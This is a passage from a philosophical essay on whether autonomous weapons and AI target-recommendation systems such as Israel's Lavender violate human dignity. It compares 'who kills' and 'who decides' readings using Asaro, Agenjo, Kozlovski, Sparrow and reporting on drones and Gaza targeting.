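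If the dignity objection is about who decides, this grouping combines two different cases. Software that continues an attack on a ship a person has marked does not change that person's choice, but software that selects one ship from a group determines which crew dies. The objection can apply even though the missile is aimed at a ship and not at a person, because a weapon that attacks only objects can still determine which people are killed.

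### The time between choice and impact

A defender of the who-kills reading can also reply that the facts behind the pilot's choice can change before the drone strikes. Small attack drones fly at up to about 70 miles per hour. At that speed, a drone takes about 13 seconds to cover 400 metres and just over a minute to cover 2,000. In a minute, a soldier could throw down his rifle and raise his hands, or a shell from another unit could knock him unconscious. In either case, the law would then protect him from attack, as Article 36 notes. The law also requires attackers to be able to suspend or cancel an attack that would cause disproportionate harm to civilians. NORDA made its module more useful by extending the range of the lock, but this also left more time for circumstances to change.

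The pilot can respond to a surrender if the radio link is still working. But crews want the software mainly for attacks in which they expect to lose the link, and in those attacks the pilot may be unable to call off the drone.

The drone has not necessarily become the decider. Article 36 describes the concern that humans no longer consider a person in real time but have "factored" that person into a process they set up beforehand. The mercy argument raises a similar problem.

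When a drone follows a marked man, the pilot has already decided that he should die. The drone only tracks a patch of the image, and would keep tracking it if he raised his hands. Nobody can reconsider the pilot's decision at that point, which is a serious problem if the man surrenders in the minute before the strike, and a good reason to keep that interval short. But an artillery shell can also spend a minute in the air, and its crew can't call it back either, so the delay doesn't show that the machine has taken over the decision.

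If only up-to-date information mattered, a drone that picks its own target within an area could be better than one that follows a marked target. It classifies people shortly before it attacks them, and a designer could try to train it to spare anyone with raised hands. It would still be objectionable under the who-decides reading, because no human has made a judgement about the person it kills.

Following a target can sometimes turn into choosing one. NORDA's test used a single car in open country, so the software did not have to tell it apart from other traffic. Suppose a pilot locks on to one soldier, who runs into a group, and the software then follows a different man. No human picked the second man, but the software's output determines that he dies. This would be a mistake, but a pilot who locks on to someone in a crowd leaves part of the choice to the software, and should know that.

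A pilot who locks a drone onto a vehicle or building has picked the people in it only as whoever is inside. Over 13 seconds this hardly matters, because the people the pilot judged to be there are almost certainly still there. It matters much more for the long-range drones that X-Drone's software guides, which may fly 500 kilometres to a target. By the time one arrives, different people may be there, and no human has made any judgement about them. A long delay can therefore undermine the human choice, but the same would be true of a slow missile with no software on board.

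Software can also influence the choice before the pilot locks on. The Bumblebee's display puts bright green squares around possible targets, including soldiers on foot, often before the pilot has spotted them. This may make no difference if the pilot studies the picture and judges for himself that a marked man is an enemy fighter he should attack. But if he locks on because of the green square and because he expects to lose the signal at any moment, the software has singled out the man and the pilot may have done little more than approve the selection.

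## Asaro's case of an operator approving a list of targets

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) imagined an operator with little training who watches a list of targets scroll down a screen, and must verify each one and press a button to authorise an attack on it. The operator is in a similar position to a pilot who marks a man because software has already drawn a green square around him. Asaro thinks such an operator "may be no better than an automaton" if they have to decide too quickly to deliberate, lack the information for a meaningful decision, or work under extreme physical and emotional stress.

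The scenario takes up only a few lines of an article arguing for a treaty against autonomous weapons. But it is nearly the reverse of Heyns's robot, because a human performs the last deliberate act before the killing and may have had no part in choosing the victim.

Asaro doesn't say who drew up the list, but he probably means software, since he is discussing automated systems that keep a human in the process. Suppose instead that analysts spent a week on each name and a senior officer concluded that each man should die. The operator would then be like a gunner who receives coordinates, and their failure to think about the targets would matter little, because others had already done so. If software compiled the list, nobody has thought about these men at all. The operator does the same thing in both cases, so if only the second wrongs the targets, the wrong can't lie in who presses the button.

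### What the operator needs

Asaro calls the presence of a human in the decision "a necessary, but not a sufficient requirement". The person who verifies targets and initiates force must also have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. Article 36 similarly told diplomats in its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW* (2014) that having a person "touching" the loop does not mean human control is adequate.

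Time, training and information all affect whether the operator can consider the target properly. An operator who expects to be held accountable for a death may think harder about it, but punishing them afterwards doesn't change how well they considered the target. Asaro observes that people tend to hold someone less responsible for a decision made in haste or under duress. He places some of the blame on the designers, because he thinks it is irresponsible to build a system that makes such decisions likely.

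An officer could meet all four conditions and still spend the hour without considering the targets. The conditions only make a real decision possible, and Asaro wants a treaty to require the decision itself. Under his principle, nobody may take human lives without an informed and considered human decision about those lives in every use of force. The principle requires a decision for each use of force, not for each person, so one decision could cover an attack on a trench with thirty soldiers in it. Attacking a list of thirty men in thirty different houses would need thirty decisions, so an operator who approved the whole list at once would not meet the requirement.

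In Carnegie Council's podcast interview *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), Asaro said that precision bombs cut the American military's cost per target about tenfold, and that its target lists then grew tenfold. He was explaining why accurate weapons may not reduce civilian deaths, but longer lists also leave less time to consider each target. If ten officers each work ten hours, they have an hour per name for a list of 100 and six minutes per name for a list of 1,000. Israeli intelligence officers who used Lavender told +972 Magazine, in *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, that they spent about 20 seconds signing off on a strike.

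Asaro raised the same concern about the war in Iran. In a March 2026 interview with AFP (Malay Mail, 2026), he said that the United States and Israel had probably used AI to identify targets there. He inferred this from the number of targets and what seemed to be a very short planning phase. He asked how far humans were "actually reviewing the specific targets" and checking their legality and military value before authorising strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officers supposedly review every target before anyone issues a strike order.

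Much of the interview concerned a strike on a school in Minab that Iran says killed more than 150 people. Asaro wondered whether the cause was old data, a weapon that fell short or a machine's faulty conclusion, though it is not known whether AI played any part. Those are questions about accuracy and accountability, whereas the question about review applies equally to a strike that killed its intended target.

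### Why a machine can't hold the authority to kill

In an army, authority to use force passes down from the commander-in-chief to the private. Asaro argues that at each level, the person who receives this authority also takes on the duty to determine that force is appropriate, and the person who delegates it must oversee them. A machine is not a responsible agent and can't take on that duty, so nobody can delegate the authority to it.

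MacIntosh (2017) replies that people already appoint deputies whom they do not directly control, and that there are established legal and moral ways to handle this. On this view, robot deputies raise few new philosophical problems beyond the limits of the technology at any given time. It is also odd to say that anyone delegates authority to a thing that is not an agent, just as it would be odd to say that a gunner delegates authority to a shell.

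Asaro's argument can be restated without the word "delegate". Suppose that authority to kill comes with a duty to determine whether the particular deaths are justified. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has not determined this about the people it will kill, and the weapon can't do it on the commander's behalf, so nobody has performed the duty. In this version, the operator at the screen also has the duty and may never perform it. The remaining dispute is whether people with authority to kill have this duty, or only a duty to make sure that the right people die. MacIntosh's position is much easier to hold if only the result matters.

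This is why Asaro doesn't think we could answer the objection by building better machines. Like Heyns after him, he distinguishes whether a machine could make these decisions well from whether it should make them. In matters of justice, he writes, no level of performance would make an automated system an acceptable replacement for a human. If a juror lets a friend with better judgement decide how she votes, the verdict may be more reliable, but the defendant was entitled to the juror's own judgement and didn't get it.

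Some of Asaro's supporting claims are now out of date. In 2012 he wrote that no known computational system could consider incompatible perspectives and draw insight from them, as legal judgement requires. Language models now routinely set out both sides of a legal dispute. So the argument has to rest on the duty to judge rather than on what machines can't do.

The juror may still listen to her friend, and Asaro likewise accepts software that advises. If a program could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would want soldiers to use it. In the 2020 interview he gave the example of a gun that doesn't fire when pointed at a civilian.

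The gun is an easy case because the soldier chooses first and the machine can only prevent a killing. Suppose a soldier wrongly aims at a civilian once in 50 times, and the gun fails to recognise one civilian in 20. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the soldier shoots a civilian once in 1,000 times. In Asaro's case, the software chooses first and the operator sees its answer before forming a view, so the operator's mistakes are likely to follow the software's. An operator who approves everything catches none of the software's mistakes.

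When an advisory system classifies a man as a combatant, the officer must still decide whether it is necessary to kill him. Asaro told Carnegie Council that this judgement of necessity must remain with the human. The officer therefore has a role even if the software is better at classifying people. On classification alone, an officer who always follows the software's advice seems to add nothing, and one who overrules it will usually be wrong. But an officer could accept every classification and still refuse some of the strikes.

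Asaro's statements sometimes fit the who-kills reading better. In the same interview he said that killing in war is permissible only because "a human moral agent" is actively defending themselves or another such agent. Taken literally, this would rule out Heyns's robot, since no human in the building is defending anyone, but it would also rule out a lot of ordinary warfare, including attacks on sleeping soldiers. Asaro then explained that machines can't determine when it is necessary to take a life, which is a point about deciding. The ICRC's report on a 2014 expert meeting where Asaro spoke also shifts from killing to deciding, in a single sentence. It records the view that nobody may delegate "killing capacity" to a machine, and gives as the reason that the decision must remain with humans.

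### Whether the law already requires human judgement

The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban, say that the moral objection to removing humans is hard to address because it rests on a principle that people either accept or don't. Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law of war.

His main example is the rule that civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting. Under ICRC guidelines, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. A man firing a rifle from his doorway remains a protected civilian if he is defending his family against looters, because he isn't acting to support a side, but he may be a target if he is covering a retreat. To tell the difference, an attacker has to interpret his situation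 and intentions. Asaro concludes that the law imposes a duty on combatants to deliberate about the harm their actions might cause, rather than prescribing a calculation.

The law probably speaks of human combatants only because there were no others when it was written, but that doesn't settle whether only a human can perform the duty to deliberate. A more serious difficulty is that the duty mostly protects people other than the intended targets. Asaro says that judgements of proportionality weigh the lives of civilians and combatants against military objectives, but the usual rule counts only the expected harm to civilians and civilian property, so an enemy soldier's life does not count against a strike meant to kill him. The dignity objection is supposed to cover lawful targets too, and the rules Asaro cites give them little protection.

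### A hearing for an enemy soldier

Asaro's other legal argument, from due process, could give a lawful target stronger grounds for objection. He describes due process as the right to question the rules and how officials apply them in a given case, and to appeal to human understanding. He thinks replacing judges with computers would destroy this right even if the computers made fewer mistakes.

But human soldiers don't give each other due process either. A sniper doesn't tell an enemy officer that he is on a target list, show him the evidence or let him answer it. If killing people without a hearing violates their dignity, then nearly all killing in war does. Sharkey (2018) points out that other weapons also compromise human dignity, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

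The best reply is that a person can be owed consideration without being owed a hearing. Suppose the police ask a judge for a warrant to search a house. The suspect isn't there and may not know about the request, but the judge must still read it. A judge who signs without reading has failed the suspect, even if the police have the right house and find what they are looking for. The suspect's absence makes the judge's attention more important, because nobody else will ask whether the search is justified. A targeted man is in a similar position, except that he can't challenge the decision afterwards. This fits Asaro's account, in which people in a legal system assess how well abstract rules match a concrete situation.

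The reply works better for some targets than for others. When a soldier in uniform is firing from a trench, there is little doubt about which rule applies, and thinking longer could only give an attacker reasons to spare him that the law doesn't require. When software picks a man out of a civilian population because of whom he telephones, the only question is whether he fits the rule. The people on the operator's screen in Asaro's case are likely to be of this second kind. Even if the software is right about such a man, the operator who never looked at his file has failed him, just as the judge failed the suspect.

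The comparison with a search warrant supports the view that the dignity objection depends on who decides. The suspect has no complaint about who carries out the search, and a warrant that a judge has read carefully is no worse if a robot does it.

### Software that only nominates

Asaro wants a treaty to regulate how people decide to use a weapon rather than ban a particular device. It therefore matters whether software that only proposes names would count as an autonomous weapon system. He gives two answers in consecutive sentences of his article.

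Asaro starts from the Air Force's six steps and says the crucial question is whether a system "automates either the target or the engage steps independently of direct human control". He then defines the class as systems capable of "selecting targets and initiating the use of potentially lethal force" without deliberate and specific human consideration. Automating either step is enough under the first statement, but the definition requires both. His other definitions in the article don't support "either", since one requires both and another mentions only initiating force.

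Under the "either" version, the answer depends on whether the staff check the names before approving them. Software that suggests names and leaves the legal checks and approval to people automates part of the find step but neither of the steps Asaro mentions. If the operator approves every name unread, however, the software has in effect performed the target step, and the arrangement counts as an autonomous weapon system even though a person presses the button.

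This version would also cover Heyns's robot, because the engage step includes confirming that the target is hostile, and the robot in the building does this itself. Yet Asaro's principle requires an informed and considered decision about the life at stake, and the officer who chose the commander as the target may well have made one. The "either" definition is therefore stricter than the principle it is supposed to express.

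Under the version that requires both, software that only names people seems to fall outside the class, however carelessly anyone reviews the names, because it initiates nothing. But Asaro explains in a footnote that he writes "system" because the parts of an autonomous weapon can be in different places. A computer might receive pictures from a surveillance drone and direct a guided weapon somewhere else, with only communications links between them. By the same reasoning, one can treat the targeting software, the operator and the bomber as a single system, which selects and kills people without human consideration if the operator is no better than an automaton.

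Asaro might resist this, since in his footnote the whole process runs without human intervention, and pressing a button is an intervention. The question is then whether a weapon is autonomous only if no person takes part, or also if a person takes part without thinking about the decision. Most of Asaro's wording supports the second answer. One of his definitions requires a "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision", and an operator who approves names without reading them hasn't made one.

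Campaigners have generally kept the narrower definition and objected to the software separately. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition Asaro vice-chairs, says that Habsora (the Gospel), which recommends targets to the Israeli military, is not an autonomous weapon. It still objects to the system's reported use in Gaza, citing concerns about human control and what it calls digital dehumanisation. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) makes demands about how life-and-death decisions are made, which apply whether or not the software counts as a weapon. It calls on governments to ensure that these decisions are not automated in practice, that people make them deliberately and with adequate information, and that military systems run at a speed and scale their users can cope with. These demands are close to Asaro's conditions.

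Asaro has since added a different argument. In an interview with Emma Minor in *Choice in the Age of AI*, he cited automated targeting in Gaza as a sign that military AI had arrived, and supported a ban on weapons designed to target humans. He said that a machine has to create a digital representation of a person to detect them, and that any such representation is "intrinsically reductive". But the gun that won't fire at civilians also has to represent them digitally, and it hardly wrongs the people it spares. So the representation can't be enough to wrong someone by itself, and the same is true of the face template that Heyns's robot would need.

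In 2020 Asaro suggested that a treaty need not define autonomy technically, and could instead require states to demonstrate how humans control each weapon. Under that test, a state whose operator approves a list of targets would have to show how long the operator spent on each name, what they knew about that person, and whether they ever refused to approve one.

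## Lavender, a system that named people for officers to approve

For *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked directly with software that produced targets. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender to find junior members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to check that the person was male.

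### From a score to a strike

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill someone at home had to complete a process the army called "incrimination". The officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing and found out where he lived and when he was there. Staff could do this for a few dozen commanders. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of the armed wing, whatever his rank, as a target who could be killed at home. Abraham's sources said the army turned to software because it now had tens of thousands of people to find.

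Lavender learned what known militants had in common, then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same features. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit behind such tools, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

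The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), calls the method positive-unlabeled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and a large unclassified population, and scores each person by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants. Someone must then set a threshold to turn the scores into a list of targets.

At first, Lavender only assisted analysts. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, without looking at the underlying intelligence. An officer listened for a male voice to check that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted an officer when one entered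 his family's house. The air force then bombed the house. Two sources said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that the "system" is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify targets independently, and that commanders assess the likely harm to civilians for each strike.

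Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a machine that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also insisted that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army had software of this kind, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the names.

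The evidence about review is mostly anonymous testimony. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the army was describing how it meant the tools to work, while the officers were describing how people used them, and notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. The law professor Michael Schmitt replies in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that reviewing Lavender's output is only one step, and that a more senior analyst and a planning cell would normally consider the target afterwards. But Schmitt has no first-hand knowledge of how the army used the system. One of Abraham's sources said that for junior targets the only remaining question was whether the number of civilians in the building allowed an attack.

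Later reporting has added testimony but hasn't settled the dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's term for expected civilian casualties. In the film, according to Balmer's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026), intelligence officers and soldiers say the military routinely built mass civilian deaths into its targeting decisions. Because Abraham also wrote the original investigation, the film is not fully independent confirmation of it.

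### What the numbers imply

Kozlovski (2024) points out in *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* that if 10% of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take about 206 hours, so ten officers working ten-hour days could finish in just over two days. At an hour per name, they would need about a year.

The check for sex would have caught few of the errors. If 700 of the 3,700 people marked in error were women, the other 3,000 would be men, and the sources said no other check existed to find them. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said most mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, any of whom would pass the check.

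The 10% figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 400 names, chance alone could put the true rate between about 7% and 13%, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. More seriously, the sample measured accuracy only at the threshold in force at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering it adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so a larger share of them are likely to be errors. If 10% of the first 20,000 people Lavender marked were errors, and 30% of the next 17,000 were, the list would contain 7,100 errors.

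The figure is also doubtful given the number of militants in Gaza. Schmitt puts the strength of Hamas's armed wing at 30,000 to 40,000 when the war began, with a few thousand more in Islamic Jihad. If 33,300 of the marked people really were militants, Lavender had found roughly three quarters of the total, or more. That would be remarkable, because Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war. The army was more likely using a loose definition of "militant". One source said that the training data included civil defence workers, and B. said that at broader settings the machine marked police officers.

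Many of the marked men may never have been attacked. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, and that total presumably includes many buildings that had nothing to do with Lavender. Some strikes hit a house when the marked man was out, and neither the software nor an officer had singled out the people who died in those strikes.

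### Agenjo's two violations

The legal researcher Adrián Agenjo argues in *Lavender Unveiled* that Lavender violated human dignity both by depersonalising people, turning them into ratings and so into objects to destroy, and by bypassing human judgement.

The complaint about depersonalisation applies to far more people than the army attacked. A grandmother with a score of 3 has been reduced to data just as much as a man with a score of 93. If rating people is enough to violate their dignity, Lavender violated the dignity of about two million people before anyone dropped a bomb. That may be true, but the wrong would be one of surveillance, and the dignity objection is about killing. The data-point argument also leaves open what the killing adds.

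A better version of Agenjo's complaint is that the man is wronged because the officer considers nothing about him except the score. An officer who read his file might learn that he had left Hamas years ago, or that he only helped with deliveries. One of Abraham's sources asked whether such people count as operatives. If nobody reads the file, these facts can't affect what happens to him. This version is very close to the complaint about human judgement.

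Agenjo supports that complaint with the idea that people have a right to a deliberative process, involving human considerations, before others settle their fate. He compares Lavender's targets to prisoners serving life sentences with no possibility of review, which have been held to violate dignity because they give up on the prisoner. The comparison isn't exact, because a judge did consider the prisoner's case at the start, and the wrong is the later refusal to review it. The Lavender officers say nobody properly considered the targets' cases in the first place. That seems worse, though an enemy fighter has a weaker claim to be heard than a prisoner.

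Both violations can occur without a machine firing the weapon. Pilots bombed the houses, and three of the officers said that strikes on junior targets used only unguided bombs, because the army didn't want to waste expensive ones on them. (The IDF say that a clear majority of their munitions were precision-guided.) An unguided bomb is less autonomous than a Ukrainian drone that steers towards the target a pilot has marked. If drones had carried out these strikes, Agenjo could make the same two complaints, and neither would be stronger.

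Someone who thinks dignity depends on who kills therefore has to say that these strikes did not violate the dignity of the men they targeted. That isn't absurd, since someone with this view can still condemn the strikes because they killed families and because the army knew the list contained errors and made so little effort to find them. Those reasons are serious enough to explain most people's horror at the reports, so the horror alone is poor evidence for the dignity objection.

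To set those reasons aside, suppose Lavender marked a man who really was a fighter and lived alone, and the bomb killed nobody else. The officer who approved the strike knew that the man's score was high and his voice was male. Agenjo has to say that this man was wronged too. Agenjo also criticises the error rate, but the man can't complain about that, because Lavender identified him correctly. Some readers will feel that he therefore has no grounds for complaint at all. Those who still think something was wrong can hardly object to the human pilot, and will probably object that the officer spent only 20 seconds on the approval.

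Agenjo does not answer B.'s defence of the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and that everyone there had lost someone on 7 October. The human judgement that Agenjo wants might have been vengeful. This is a serious point about accuracy, since an angry analyst may mistake civilians for militants.

But even if the machine rated each person without emotion, the anger could still influence the result, because people under pressure set the score threshold. B. also said that superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets, and that the officers responded by attacking people with lower scores. B. added that the machine's coldness "made it easier", which is a reason to worry that the system removed hesitation along with prejudice.

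### Why having an officer approve was not enough

Kozlovski, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, asks whether systems that only recommend targets escape the usual objections to autonomous weapons. He sorts them into three groups: that nobody can write morality down as rules for a machine, that nobody is responsible when a machine kills wrongly, and that letting an algorithm decide who dies is dehumanising.

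He thinks a recommendation system does well in theory because it keeps people involved in the decision. He uses Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini's account of human control, in which a person must be able to stop an attack if it is unlawful, must be answerable for it, and must ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. An analyst who examines each recommendation and is free to reject it can meet all three requirements.

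Kozlovski then argues that the reported use of Lavender left nobody filling these roles. The analyst could stop an attack on a woman, but could not tell that a man was a civil defence worker. On moral agency, B. said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. The process also fell well short of Asaro's conditions, at least those on time and information.

Kozlovski's argument about responsibility is weaker. He worries that analysts who only followed a protocol may not be to blame, that people lose their sense of responsibility when they rely on a machine, and that nobody can fully explain how such a complex system arrives at a score. But an officer given a score that nobody can explain can still refuse to bomb the house. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), by Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer, argues that officials who had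 control but didn't use it can't escape legal responsibility by claiming they lacked it. Giving up that control may itself have broken the law.

Wiese and Langer seem to be right about this, but showing that an officer is answerable for a death doesn't show that he made any judgement about the person who died. Someone can fill one of Kozlovski's three roles while no one fills another. Shany and Shereshevsky's appeal to criminal responsibility has the same limitation.

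Kozlovski also describes software that estimated how many civilians were in a house. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the proportion of people thought to have left the neighbourhood. If a house had five residents and half the neighbourhood had gone, the estimate would be 2.5 people. Kozlovski objects that there is no such thing as half a person. A similar estimate would be unremarkable in planning hospital beds, but this one is disturbing because it could replace finding out who was at home. A clerk could have done the same sum by hand, so the complaint is not mainly about machines either.

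He also says that Lavender is not a neutral tool. He thinks its designers built it because they saw human judgement as a "bottleneck", and he doubts that anyone would treat its output as only a starting point in practice. Abraham reports that the army did use Lavender as an aid for about two weeks before it authorised officers to rely on its lists, which counts against this view. The main change was to the officers' instructions, so there is a strong case that the people who gave those instructions were the real deciders.

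### The people who set the policy

Several human decisions shaped who died. Commanders extended the category of human targets from senior commanders to every member of the armed wing. People set the threshold and later lowered it. The army chose to attack men at home, decided how many civilians it was prepared to kill with each of them, and dropped the requirement to review the evidence. Experts told +972 Magazine soon after the investigation that the killing in Gaza resulted from such decisions. Wiese and Langer likewise identify human choices at three levels: programming the system, commanding its use and operating it day to day.

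Political leaders were also pressing for more strikes. Ben Daniel recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where the chief of staff reported that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel concludes that Israel's leaders intended to kill on a large scale and that AI gave them the means to do it. Abraham now emphasizes intent too. He told Screen Daily that the error rate mentioned in *NAZA* was not the issue, because the mass killing of civilians happened "in a calculated way, with full knowledge".

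On this view, people wanted a certain amount of killing and arranged a process to deliver it, so it is misleading to say that a machine chose who died. Blaming the software may even help those people by making their decision look like a technical fault.

This is convincing as an account of responsibility, but a commander can choose a policy without choosing the people it applies to. Suppose he lowers the threshold from 80 to 75. He has decided that everyone with a score from 75 to 79 may now be attacked, but he doesn't know who they are and may not know how many there are. His decision controls how long the list is, while the software determines which names are on it. If the software had weighed phone records a little differently, he would have given the same order for the same reasons, and different men would have died.

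A military draft by lottery works in a similar way. A minister decides that the army needs 10,000 men, and a draw determines which ones. If a conscript dies, his mother can rightly blame the minister, who is responsible for using a lottery. But the minister did not choose her son. The army took him and not her neighbour's son because of the draw.

The commander's defenders could answer that he did choose, because he chose a category of people. The law of war lets commanders attack members of an armed group without considering each one individually, and Heyns accepted this. If an officer who orders an attack on thirty soldiers in a trench has decided about them, perhaps a commander who orders attacks on every member of Hamas's armed wing has decided about its members too.

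The two orders differ in how much they leave undecided. The officer can see who is in the trench, and anyone who carries out the order will attack the same thirty people. Junior Hamas members lived among civilians, and by B.'s account Israel did not know who most of them were. So an order to attack all of them left most of the choice of who would die to whoever or whatever identified them, which the officers say was Lavender.

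Even if people wrote the rule that Lavender applied, writing it was not a judgement about any individual, because an analyst who wrote every line would still not know whom it would pick out. Accounts differ on how much of the rule people wrote, which affects how far humans chose the category. Elliott describes the system roughly as one in which a human specifies the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds people who have them. In Rehak's account, the software works out for itself which patterns distinguish the confirmed cases. The book by Unit 8200's commander describes a mixture, in which people select the features at first and the machine later finds its own.

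Human involvement with particular names doesn't guarantee such a judgement either. One of Abraham's sources said that he once added about 1,200 targets to the tracking system in a single day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. Even at 20 seconds each, considering them would have taken nearly seven hours. He later thought that putting those people forward to be killed had been a serious decision. But his reason, that the army needed more targets, applied equally to the people he added and the people he left out.

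The who-decides reading fits this case only if it requires a human to make a judgement about the person, not merely to select the name. The same complaint would then apply to lists that people draw up themselves by applying a fixed rule, without considering any of the people on them.

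## A recommendation that a person reviews with care

Suppose software recommends a man as a target because his phone is often near mortar positions, and a trained officer, a major, spends a whole afternoon reviewing his case. She reads his intercepted messages and watches drone footage of his house. She asks a colleague who hasn't seen the software's score to look at the same material. She concludes that he commands a mortar team that shells a town most nights, and she considers whether her unit could capture him or leave him alone. Then she orders a strike and a pilot carries it out. The man lives alone, and the bomb hurts nobody else. The major has the time, training, information and accountability that Asaro asks for.

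On the who-kills reading, the objection doesn't apply here, because a human drops the bomb. It doesn't apply on the who-decides reading either, because the major decided whether to kill the mortar commander. The commander might still complain that a machine picked him, since nobody would otherwise have opened his file and a slightly different program would have sent the major someone else's. But a sentry who shoots an enemy soldier coming round a corner didn't pick him out of the enemy army either. Chance brought the soldier round the corner, much as the software brought the commander's file to the major, and the sentry still judged what to do about him.

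This reply works only if her answer was a real one, and if dignity requires nothing more than a human judgement about the person.

### Killing as a relation between persons

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow looks for the wrong in the relation between the person who kills and the person who dies. He starts from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay on war. Nagel held that whatever one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject" and must express an attitude to him, not just to the situation. Sparrow takes this to mean that attackers must maintain an "interpersonal" relationship even with people they are about to kill. They needn't meet their targets, but they must acknowledge the features that make someone a legitimate target, and so grant that a person without those features might have a right not to be attacked.

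When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, Sparrow writes, "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether the target should live. He then objects to his own argument. A robot that isn't a moral agent may be only a tool, in which case the relationship could hold between the target and the officer who released the robot. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does someone who lays a mine or fires a missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If the relationship can hold in those cases, it is hard to see why it couldn't hold when the weapon is a robot.

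Sparrow therefore relies on a different argument, that what counts as respect depends partly on social convention. For example, mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong because it expresses contempt, even though it causes him no suffering. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, and infers that most people think sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. So even if the officer has a relationship with the robot's victims, it is a disrespectful one.

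The argument about the missing relationship concerns who decides, and the major's review meets its requirement. The argument from convention concerns the means of killing. It supports the who-kills reading better than anything in Heyns or Asaro, because an officer could choose a victim with great care and still send something degrading to kill him. But it doesn't obviously apply to the major, who sent a pilot. It would apply if being on a machine's list were also degrading by convention, but Sparrow gives no evidence of such a convention. Even his evidence about robots is ambiguous, since people who picture a killer robot usually picture it choosing its victims as well. He concedes that relying on convention makes the case against these weapons much weaker than their critics might like.

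Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016), in a response also called *Robots and Respect*, argue that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons is consistent with respect. Their claim about accepted weapons is a strong reply to the argument about the missing relationship, and Sparrow had already conceded much of it. Their claim about civilians does less to show that the man who dies is respected, because he is a fighter and sparing his neighbours is not a way of respecting him.

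Sparrow replied in *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016) that using a weapon that is evil in itself is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". Jenkins and Purves, writing with Michael Skerker, objected that the weapons people usually put in this category, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, while autonomous weapons need not.

### What soldiers agree to

That later paper, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, offers an objection of its own. It treats soldiers on opposing sides as parties to a contract:

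1. By enlisting, a soldier gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. A civilian who shoots him still wrongs him.
2. Only a duty-bearer, someone who can understand moral reasons and the value of a life, can receive this permission.
3. A machine is not a duty-bearer.
4. Nor can an officer pass the permission on to a machine, just as an accountant who may see a client's papers may not send them to another firm.
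5. So an officer who uses an autonomous weapon to target enemy soldiers wrongs them.

The major passes this test. A missile officer on a submarine also passes, even though he never sees his victims, because he makes the targeting decision himself and can grasp how serious it is.

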